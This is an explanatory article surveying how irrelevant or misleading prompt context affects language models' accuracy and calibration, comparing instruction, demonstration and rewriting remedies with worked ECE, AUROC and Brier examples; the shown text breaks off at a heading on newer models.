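# Prompting remedies for distractor context, and whether they restore calibration

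## Distractor context and the three prompting remedies

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it. The prompt usually contains more than a question. A search tool may add ten documents of which only two are relevant, or an old conversation about holiday plans may precede a question about tax. Material in the prompt that has no bearing on the correct answer is called a distractor. Distractors can make a model's answers worse, and can leave the model as confident as before or more so. Three remedies work by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. Most studies have judged them by how many correct answers they restore. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether they also make the model's confidence trustworthy again.

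Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built GSM-IC, a collection of school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The distractor, placed just before the question, says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. His age doesn't affect the answer, which is still 24. The version without that sentence is the clean prompt. Both the harm from a distractor and the recovery from a remedy are measured against the score on clean prompts.

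*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, uses a stricter definition, under which a rule is a distractor only if adding it to the premises leaves the verdict (true, false or unknown) on every possible conclusion unchanged. The sentence about Claire's father fails that test because it settles how old he is. For a prompt with a single question, the looser test is enough, namely that removing the material doesn't change the correct answer.

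### Irrelevant and misleading material

Prompts can also contain material that supports a wrong answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls such material counterfactual and distinguishes it from irrelevant material, using the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as an example. If "Computers are useful" comes before that sentence, the addition is irrelevant, whereas "The capital of Germany is Munich" is counterfactual. A user's remark that he is fairly sure it's Munich is also misleading.

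Irrelevant text gives a reader no reason to change anything, but a counterfactual passage is evidence, though bad evidence, and a reader who cannot check it has some reason to feel less sure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer from retrieved documents, and in *NOVA* they write separate rules for the two cases. A model given irrelevant passages should keep about the same answer and confidence it would have had without them, while a model given counterfactual passages should fall back on what it knew before it read anything.

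Irrelevant text and text that suggests an answer can do similar damage. In the example about Germany, a longer irrelevant sentence about computers and simulations lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 2.3, and the sentence about Munich lowers it by 2.6. This may be why studies so often pool the two. Liu and colleagues call both "noise", though they report them separately. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) counts as distractors random documents, random chat histories and "hard negatives", which are texts that a language model wrote to resemble the question. A text written to look like evidence can easily suggest an answer, so a drop under hard negatives is weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant text itself.

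### How distractible models are

In the widely cited *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, into templates with exchangeable names and numbers. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

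Every model in the study lost accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Even o1-preview, which did best, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns from their training data rather than really reason.

These results may be less dramatic than they seem, because some of the added clauses are not clearly irrelevant. One problem is to work out how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the calculation. That is wrong according to the answer key, but a person might also wonder why the problem includes the donation.

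A retest in March 2026 followed up on this suspicion. Because the original NoOp problems were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new distractor clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published NoOp examples as a style guide, and 945 were usable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant, on the grounds that a model from another family would not share Claude's blind spots. GPT-5.5 passed a clause about a bulk discount on 50 or more anchors in a problem about a smaller order, but not a remark that officials had later confirmed three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, since that plausibly changes his total.

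The models tested were GPT-4o (the version current when the original paper came out), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 audited questions, it shrank to 0–2 percentage points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero for any model.

GPT-4o is the same old model, yet it recovers along with the newer ones, so the improvement comes from cleaner questions rather than two years of progress. A good part of what GSM-NoOp measured was probably ambiguity. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, though. The two auditors agreed poorly (Opus would have kept 36% of the clauses, GPT-5.5 kept 12%), although the drops vanished under either one's selection. With 117 questions, a loss of 2 points is two or three wrong answers, so the test could easily miss a small real effect. The audit may also have removed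 the most misleading distractors along with the unfair ones, since clauses mislead models for much the same reason they make auditors hesitate.

Other tests from 2026 also find the strongest models hard to distract, at least on average. In the logic puzzles of Zheng and colleagues, adding 20 distractor rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 99.65% to 98.78% and that of GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, from 98.09% to 96.35%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more, falling from 85.94% to 76.56%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 76.74% to 50.35%. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 fell from 68.06% to 54.69%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which surrounds a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules, found most of its open-weight models steady with up to 32 such rules. Size did not reliably predict resistance to distraction, since Qwen3.5-9B was still perfect at 128 rules while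 the larger DeepSeek-R1 14B had dropped to 65% at 64.

Lee and colleagues report much heavier losses. Across eleven datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on clean prompts, 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with a random chat history and 48.0 with hard negatives. These averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight, and some of the lowest came from tasks where the model acts as an agent with tools. On a simulated retail service desk, a random chat history lowered the score from 74.8 to 40.0. This may be because an agent has to treat the earlier text as a record of what has happened so far, whereas a maths problem is complete in itself, so a model can ignore the text before it.

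Average accuracy can also hide large changes on individual questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions (tokens are the word fragments that models process). They sampled 20 answers to each question with this padding and 20 without. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.0 for GPT-5.5, after a correction for sampling noise. Both models ran without reasoning in this comparison. Letting GPT-5.4 reason even a little made the changes much smaller, but accuracy on some questions still fell sharply at the highest reasoning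 setting.

That study also found that when a model was already uncertain about a question without padding, its answer tended to shift more once padding was added. The rank correlation is modest (0.21) and doesn't indicate the direction of the shift. Still, a model's uncertainty gives some information about which answers a distractor might overturn, so a user who could see it could use it to help choose which answers to double-check.

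### The three remedies

Instructed prompting adds a sentence telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues worded theirs as permission ("Feel free to ignore irrelevant information") and left the model to decide what is irrelevant.

Demonstrations are solved examples that come before the real question in the prompt. When they are used to counter distraction, the example problem includes an irrelevant sentence that the worked solution does not use, so the model can copy that pattern.

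In context rewriting, a model first writes a shortened version of the context, then answers the question from that version. System 2 Attention (S2A), which Weston and Sukhbaatar introduced in 2023, works this way.

With an instruction or a demonstration, the sentence about Claire's father is still in the prompt when the model answers. A good rewrite removes that sentence, but a bad one may also remove Claire's age, and the model then can't work out the answer, 24, in the second step.

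### Reading a model's confidence

There is no single measure of how sure a model is, so researchers use several substitutes. The simplest is verbal confidence, where the prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, and the model writes, for example, "24, 90%". This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are not public. But the 90% is itself generated text and can change with the wording of the prompt, so Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with a second set of prompts.

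Confidence can be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, rather than from what it writes about its confidence. If the model answers "24", the probability it gave to that token can serve as its confidence in the answer. One drawback is that different wordings of the same answer ("24", "twenty-four") split the probability. Another arises when the model reasons before it answers. Once it has written that 88 minus 5 is 83, it may put nearly all its probability on the total that follows. That probability then reflects how well the total fits the working, not whether the five small kiwis should have been subtracted.

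P(True) prompts the model with a question and its own proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is its confidence. This avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. But if the prompt includes the distractor again, the model may make the same mistake when judging the answer as it did when producing it.

The remaining way to measure confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly. With some randomness in its output, a model will not always give the same answer, and if 17 of 20 attempts end in 24, its confidence in 24 is 85%. Shi and colleagues sampled this way to pick the majority answer, a technique called self-consistency, but the same samples also show how large the majority is. This takes twenty runs instead of one. If a distractor leads the model to the same wrong answer every time, the method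 will give 100% confidence in that answer.

Verbal confidence and token probabilities may not change in the same direction when distractors are added. Liu and colleagues gave two open models of about 8 billion parameters a passage with the correct answer, then added two irrelevant passages. Average verbal confidence rose, but it became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues measured token probabilities while increasing the number of hard negatives from zero to ten, and found that the probabilities spread over more alternatives, which means lower confidence. The two experiments used different kinds of distractor on different tasks, so they do not show that models detect the distraction internally but fail to report it. They do show that a claim about a model's confidence under distraction is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

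A remedy can make more answers right and leave the remaining errors just as confident. Suppose a model answers 100 clean questions, gets 90 right and states 90% confidence each time. With a distractor in every prompt, it gets 70 right and still states 90%. An added instruction raises the number right to 80, again at 90% confidence. By the usual measure, the instruction has repaired half the damage. It is less help to someone relying on a single answer, because 20 of the 100 are still wrong and have the same stated confidence as the rest. Do the three remedies only make more answers right, or do they also make the stated confidence a reliable guide again?

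## What it would mean to restore calibration

A model's confidence can be too high overall. It can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, so that a reader cannot use it to decide which answers to check. A remedy may correct one of these faults but not the other. Whether it has restored calibration therefore depends on what researchers measure and what they compare the result with.

### Measuring level and ranking

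Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Its usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in group m, accₘ the share of that group that is right, and confₘ its average confidence. The ECE is 0 when confidence matches accuracy in every group. If a model answers ten questions at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then answers ten more at 60% and gets six right, the first group is off by 0.2 and the second by 0, so the ECE is 0.1. Underconfidence raises the ECE as much as overconfidence of the same size.

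Discrimination is a model's ability to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The measure has a forbidding name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), but a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ × P(c₊ = c₋)

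Here c₊ is the confidence of the right answer and c₋ that of the wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 20 points from every one would leave it unchanged. Counting ties as half matters because models often state values close to 100% and hardly use the rest of the scale, as Liu and colleagues found on one of their datasets. Their own formula omits ties, so read literally, it would give 0 to a model that always states 90%, even though that model is no better or worse than chance.

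The Brier score responds to level and ranking together. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, call the score "strictly proper", which means that a model minimizes its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when c equals p. The ECE lacks this property, because a model can reach an ECE of 0 by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, whatever it knows about the individual questions.

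### One hundred questions and three remedies

The earlier example of 100 questions shows how far these measures can diverge. In the table, remedy A is the added instruction from that example, and remedies B and C are new.

| Prompt | Answers and stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 right, all at 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Distracted | 70 right, all at 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
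| Remedy A | 80 right, all at 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Remedy B | 70 right, all at 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Remedy C | 70 right at 0.9, 30 wrong at 0.4 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.055 |

Remedy A fixes answers. The ECE halves, although the model states exactly what it stated before.

Remedy B recovers no answers but lowers the model's average confidence to match its accuracy. Judged by ECE alone, this fully restores calibration. It helps somewhat, because a reader now knows that about three in ten answers are wrong and may decide not to rely on the model at all. But to find the errors, the reader still has to check all 100 answers.

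Remedy C also recovers no answers, but it gives every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one, so anyone who checks just the answers below 50% will find every error. Its ECE is still barely better than the distracted prompt's, because 0.9 is too low for the right answers (which adds 0.07) and 0.4 is too high for the wrong ones (which adds 0.12). This fault is easier to repair afterwards than remedy B's. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would bring the ECE to 0, whereas no such replacement could separate right from wrong answers under remedy B, which gives both the same confidence.

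It may seem odd that remedy C has a better Brier score than the clean prompt, which has 20 more right answers. The score has three parts, which add up exactly when all the answers in a group have the same confidence:

Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ/N)(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/N)(accₘ − a)² + a(1 − a)

In this formula, a is the overall accuracy. The first term is a squared version of the calibration error, the second is a reward for sorting answers into groups with different accuracies, and the third depends only on accuracy. The distracted prompt scores 0.04 − 0 + 0.21. Remedy C scores 0.055 − 0.21 + 0.21, so the reward for sorting cancels the entire penalty for its lower accuracy. Remedy A scores 0.01 − 0 + 0.16. Its Brier score is 0.08 better than with no remedy, and 0.05 of that improvement comes from the third term, which doesn't depend on confidence. The other 0.03 comes from accuracy moving closer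 to an unchanged confidence.

AUROC can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that 10 of the 30 distracted errors had a confidence of 0.4 and the other 20 had 0.9, like the right answers. The AUROC would be 0.67. If a remedy then corrected those ten answers and raised their confidence to 0.9, the model would have 80 right and 20 wrong, all at 0.9, and the AUROC would drop to 0.5. It would drop even though the model did better on every question the remedy changed, because the low-confidence errors, which were easy to spot, would be gone.

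### What to compare with

A remedy restores calibration if confidence on the distracted prompt becomes as trustworthy as it was on the clean one. The lenient way to test this is to see whether ECE, AUROC and Brier score return to their clean values. A stricter test is the rule of Liu and colleagues for irrelevant passages, which they call noise invariance. Write f(q, P) for the answer and confidence that a model gives to question q with passages P. The rule is then:

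f(q, P) ≈ f(q, P without the irrelevant passages)

This has to hold for each question, and totals can't show whether it does. With a distractor, a model might miss ten questions it had answered correctly and correctly answer ten it had missed. It would still score 90 out of 100 at 90% confidence and appear unaffected. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that gains and losses in GPT-5.5's accuracy cancelled out in much this way.

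Jawad and Caragea also hold that a reliable model keeps its answer and confidence steady, and they measure instability on each question in two ways. Prediction instability is the share of distracted prompts on which the answer changes, with each change weighted by the model's confidence in the new answer. Confidence instability is the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence across the distracted prompts. Suppose a model answers 24 with confidence 0.9, and then, with four different distractors, answers 24 at 0.9, 24 at 0.8, 24 at 0.8 and 21 at 0.7. Its prediction instability is 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.175, and its confidence instability is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

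The second measure can miss instability because rises and falls in confidence cancel before the comparison. For example, confidences of 1.0 and 0.8 around an original 0.9 count as perfectly stable. Zero instability is also the right target only when distractors are irrelevant, but Jawad and Caragea often use misleading ones, such as a line stating that Wikipedia gives some other answer.

A model that satisfies noise invariance perfectly may still be poorly calibrated. If it is overconfident on clean prompts, it will be just as overconfident on prompts with distractors. Noise invariance also doesn't specify how confident the model should be once a distractor has changed its answer. If the answer changes from 24 to 21, the 90% confidence that suited 24 doesn't suit 21, and the best remaining outcome is low confidence in 21, as under remedy C.

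In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of documents that a search tool has found. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how the model's uncertainty should change when it receives a document. If the answer stays the same, uncertainty should fall when the document supports it and rise when the document contradicts it. If the document turns a wrong answer into a right one, uncertainty should fall, and if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, uncertainty should rise. If the document is irrelevant and the answer stays the same, uncertainty should stay about the same.

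That fifth axiom is close to noise invariance, but it applies only when the answer stays the same. When an irrelevant document turns a right answer into a wrong one, none of the five axioms strictly applies, because the formal version of the fourth requires a document that supports the original answer. But Soudani and colleagues derive the fourth from the broader premise that a wrong answer should come with more uncertainty than a right one. That premise covers this case and agrees with remedy C.

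The clean prompts also differ. Soudani and colleagues compare a question plus a document with the bare question, while Liu and colleagues keep the useful passage and remove only the irrelevant ones. This choice can change the result. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B passages from an ordinary keyword search, its average ECE was 0.455, against 0.538 with no passages. Compared with the bare question, that mixture of useful and irrelevant text looks like an improvement, which hides any harm from the irrelevant part.

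### How far confidence falls short

To isolate the effect of irrelevant text, Liu and colleagues started with questions that each had a supporting passage containing the answer. They used 800 questions from each of three datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and StrategyQA) and 150 from a fourth, Bamboogle. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful passages. For a question about the political party of the American president who entered the Paris climate agreement, one irrelevant passage explains how to make sourdough bread.

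Liu and colleagues first gave the model the supporting passage alone, then the same passage with two unhelpful passages, both of one kind. They also moved the supporting passage between first, second and third place, so most of the averages below are ranges.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
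|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| + two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.595–0.618 |
| + two on the topic but unhelpful | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 | 0.127–0.137 | 0.585–0.607 |
| + two counterfactual | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 | 0.462–0.509 | 0.479–0.505 |

For Llama, two off-topic passages raised the ECE by three quarters and lowered the AUROC most of the way to chance. They did slightly more harm than on-topic passages. The pattern held in all four datasets and wherever the supporting passage was placed, with the ECE rising by 0.05 to 0.08 and the AUROC falling by about 0.1 or more.

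Liu and colleagues estimate the margin of error for both measures at ±0.035 on the larger datasets and ±0.08 on Bamboogle. Those margins are probably too narrow for AUROC, because its precision depends on the number of wrong answers, and there may be few when the prompt contains the answer. Still, a shift in the same direction on four datasets is hard to attribute to chance.

The rise in Llama's average confidence, which Liu and colleagues plot for two of the datasets, shows that its higher ECE doesn't come only from more wrong answers. They suggest that the model becomes more confident because it has more text to go on, even when the text is useless. The result fits that explanation, but they didn't test it separately, for instance by varying the length of the irrelevant passages.

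Llama also provides a real case of ECE worsening while AUROC improves. With irrelevant passages and no supporting one, its ECE was much worse, at 0.273, but its AUROC was 0.738, higher than in any row of the table. One plausible reason is that the model then has to rely on its own knowledge, and its confidence partly reflects whether it has that knowledge for a given question, whereas a supporting passage makes most questions look equally easy.

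The DeepSeek model, which is about the same size but writes out long reasoning before it answers, came much closer to the standard. Its ECE rose by no more than 0.016. Almost all of the apparent drop in its AUROC came from Bamboogle, a dataset of 150 questions, where it fell from 0.750 to between 0.489 and 0.641. Across the other three datasets, the average was 0.62 on the clean prompt and between 0.61 and 0.63 with irrelevant passages. On two of those three, however, the clean AUROC was already below 0.58, so it had little room to fall. This is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning protects confidence, but the distraction did not make this model's confidence much worse.

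Soudani and colleagues measured uncertainty from the models' sampled answers instead of asking the models to state it. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated, among other things, how improbable those answers were on average according to the model's own token probabilities. A higher figure means more uncertainty. The models they tested, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are old.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, adding one irrelevant document lowered average uncertainty from 1.29 to 1.11 for Llama 2 and from 1.51 to 0.94 for Mistral. Llama 2's average barely changed on questions where it kept its answer (0.897 before, 0.909 after), so its drop must come from questions where the document changed its answer. Becoming more certain on those questions is close to the opposite of what a user would want. Some of the drop may be harmless. If a model writes in every sample that the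 document doesn't contain the answer, the samples agree and count as low uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite, that uncertainty rose as hard negatives accumulated, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They scored each response by its ten most uncertain tokens, and the ten highest values tend to be higher in a long text than in a short one. They also found that models reason longer when distractors resemble the question. Part of the rise may therefore reflect longer reasoning rather than more doubt about the final answer.

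Liu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Leading commercial models lose much less accuracy to irrelevant text, and their confidence may also stay better calibrated, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### A lower ECE without better self-knowledge

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) reports what looks like a cure for overconfidence, which is to add distractors. But "distractors" there means wrong answer options, not distracting context. Chhikara asked nine models factual questions, first without answer options and then with four, one right and three wrong. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong ones to be plausible. The idea comes from psychology, where people tend to become less overconfident if they first consider alternatives to their own view.

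On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when the prompt listed the right answer among wrong options. All nine models improved, and Chhikara concludes that explicit wrong options can substantially reduce miscalibration. But listing the right answer also made the task far easier. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and blind guessing would score 25%.

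A model's average confidence can be estimated from the published figures. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy can never exceed the model's ECE, and equals it if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. For a badly overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE is therefore a fair estimate of average confidence. For GPT-4o the sum is 0.80 without options and 0.77 with them. For GPT-4-turbo it is 0.82 both times, although accuracy rose from 20% to 65%. Across all nine models, accuracy rose by 38 to 45 percentage points, while the sum never moved by more than 0.09. The estimate is rough, partly because the models left some of the open questions unanswered, but it is fairly clear that confidence stayed about the same while accuracy rose closer to it.

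A model with GPT-4o's accuracy that always stated 80% confidence would have done nearly as well, with its ECE falling from 0.45 to 0.07. This is remedy A on a larger scale. GPT-4o's stated confidence may also have become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but ECE doesn't measure that.

Other research makes it plausible that a model's confidence changes little when a task gets easier. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al.) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B with the pattern psychologists have found in people, who tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's is. If an overconfident model's confidence hardly changes when a task gets easier, its ECE will fall simply because its accuracy rises.

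ECE should then rise again if the task becomes easier still and accuracy overtakes confidence. Something like this seems to have happened on TriviaQA, the easiest of Chhikara's datasets. With answer options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.6%, yet its ECE also rose, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suspects that the options inflated the model's confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. If a model is wrong 4.5% of the time, overconfidence can add at most 0.045 to its ECE, even if it states 100% confidence in every answer. At least 0.038 of the 0.083 must therefore come from underconfidence.

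Any test of a prompting remedy can mislead in the same way, because a remedy that raises accuracy will usually lower an overconfident model's ECE even if the model's confidence has not changed. One way to check for this is to calculate the ECE using the new answers and the old confidences. For remedy A, this gives 0.10, the same as the ECE it achieved, so none of the improvement came from better confidence.

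## Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information

Instructed prompting is the simplest of the three remedies, since it needs neither worked examples nor a second call to the model. Researchers have known since 2023 that it can recover some of the accuracy lost to distractors, though usually a quarter of the loss or less. The most direct evidence about its effect on confidence comes from tests of four small models. In all four, an elaborate version of the instruction brought stated confidence closer to accuracy, but in three it made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

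### GSM-IC and its two scores

Shi and colleagues based GSM-IC on 100 GSM8K problems that take two to seven steps to solve. The irrelevant sentence in each variant comes from a template. It can be on or off the problem's topic, it can mention a stranger or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and its number can be similar in size to the numbers in the problem or far larger. For a problem about how many ride tickets Jeanne needs to buy, one template states how many kilometres somebody rides to the bus station every day, and another gives somebody's shoe size.

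The combinations come to 58,052 variants, and Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests on a random 4,000. They scored the results in two ways:

Micro accuracy = variants answered correctly / all variants

Macro accuracy = base problems with every variant answered correctly / all base problems

The sample has about 40 variants of each base problem, and a model must get all of them right to get credit for the problem on the macro score. If a model got 72.4% of the variants right and its errors fell at random, it would almost never get all 40 right (0.724⁴⁰ is about two in a million). Real errors cluster on certain problems, so macro scores are higher than that, but still very low. They also depend on how many variants the test includes, so they are useful mainly for comparing prompts on this benchmark.

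Distractors that fit the story's topic lowered accuracy the most. With one solved example in the prompt and no instruction to ignore irrelevant information, the main model got 80.7% of problems right when the distractor was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. A familiar character in the distractor lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, and a plausible number lowered it by 4.4 points.

Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one of their prompting techniques had already solved. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore be due to lucky initial successes, since a model that only just solved a problem might fail it after any change of wording, even a harmless one.

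### How much accuracy one sentence recovers

Shi and colleagues put their instruction to ignore irrelevant information at the start of the prompt, after the words "Solve grade school math problems" and before any solved example. Those opening words alone made no significant difference, so the gain comes from telling the model to ignore irrelevant information.

They tested two OpenAI models of the time, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, with several styles of prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved example shows its reasoning step by step. In least-to-most prompting, the solution first splits the problem into smaller questions. Program prompting has the model write a short Python program. The zero-shot prompt has no example and adds "Let's think step by step." The last column of the table divides the gain from the instruction by the loss from the distractor.

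| Model and prompt | Clean | Distracted | With instruction | Macro, without → with | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 6 → 15 | 24% |
| code-davinci-002, least to most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 18 → 25 | 19% |
| code-davinci-002, program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 5 → 6 | 8% |
| code-davinci-002, zero-shot | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 1 → 1 | 10% |
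| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 9 → 12 | 25% |
| text-davinci-003, least to most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 5 → 5 | 9% |

Micro accuracy rose in every row, but at least three quarters of the loss remained. Even in the best case, code-davinci-002 could solve only 25 of the 100 base problems with every one of the irrelevant sentences. The instruction helped text-davinci-003 less, even though OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions better.

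Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over repeated answers, helped far more than telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. With 20 solutions per problem and no such instruction, it raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%, but it used 20 times the compute.

The instruction did little harm on problems without distractors. On ordinary GSM8K problems, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points depending on the prompt, and on SVAMP, another set of school maths problems, by between −0.3 and +1.1. This suggests that the gain on GSM-IC didn't come simply from the models getting better at maths, since scores on these problems would then have risen too.

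Shi and colleagues then tried DROP, a reading test whose long passages naturally contain material that a given question doesn't need. On its football questions, a similar instruction raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across the two models and two prompting styles. DROP has no versions of its passages without the irrelevant material, so the results don't show what share of the lost accuracy the instruction recovers.

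Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat on GSM-IC with both randomly chosen and on-topic distractors. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its accuracy with either kind. Without the instruction, it solved only 51.7% of the problems with on-topic distractors, so it had plenty of room to improve.

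The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Weston and Sukhbaatar used a prompt without a solved example, the setting where Shi and colleagues found their smallest gain for code-davinci-002, 1.5 points. A solved example may help by showing how much of a problem a solution has to use, even when the example contains no distractor. Neither study tested that explanation, and the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it is right.

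Instructions did better against misleading remarks. Weston and Sukhbaatar also gave LLaMA-2-70B-chat trivia questions in which the user adds an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure" (the answer is Keanu Reeves). The model got 82.0% right without the opinions and 62.8% with them. Adding "Answer in an unbiased way" raised that to 71.7%, recovering nearly half of the loss. But the model still followed the user to a large extent. It was right only 38% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer and 92% of the time when the user suggested the right one, which is above its score without opinions. Opinions are also easier to recognise than irrelevant facts, because phrases like "I think" mark them.

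### Why the distractor keeps its influence

An instruction leaves the distractor in the prompt. The networks behind these models, called transformers, process text through an operation called attention, in which each token takes in information from the tokens before it as a weighted average. The weight of token j in the average for token i is:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is a score the network computes for the pair, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can attend to. An exponential is never zero, so every token in the prompt gets some weight, including those in a sentence the model was told to ignore.

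The weight can still become very small. Suppose 100 useful tokens each have a score of 2 and 20 distractor tokens each have a score of 0. The distractor tokens then get 2.6% of the total weight. If an instruction lowered their scores to −3, they would get 0.13%. Under this formula, an instruction can't remove a distractor's influence completely, but what remains may be too small to matter.

Some experiments suggest that irrelevant text often still affects a model's answers when it remains in the prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar compared two versions of their rewriting method on the trivia questions. Accuracy was 80.3% when the model saw only a rewritten prompt without the opinion, and 74.5% when it also saw the original prompt. Lee and colleagues measured attention directly and found that models gave distractor tokens a disproportionate share, especially when they went on to answer wrongly.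 This is a correlation, so the heavy attention may have caused the errors, or a model that was already heading for a wrong answer may have attended more to the distractor.

The direct effect of irrelevant text can also be tiny. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), an irrelevant sentence or a string of random tokens slightly lowered the raw score of the correct next word in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that Meta trained to follow instructions. Such training may already teach a model part of what an explicit instruction would add, in which case the instruction would help less.

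The instruction can also fail for the simpler reason that it doesn't identify the distractor. The model still has to judge what is irrelevant, and that may be the judgement it gets wrong. In one GSM-IC problem, Maria's $8 bar of soap lasts two months, and the task is to work out what she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The distractor is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With a least-to-most prompt, the model had Maria buying soap every ten months and answered $960. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it had her buying a bar every month and answered $96. The $96 answer uses nothing from the distractor, so a model could make this mistake while appearing to follow the instruction.

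### Newer models

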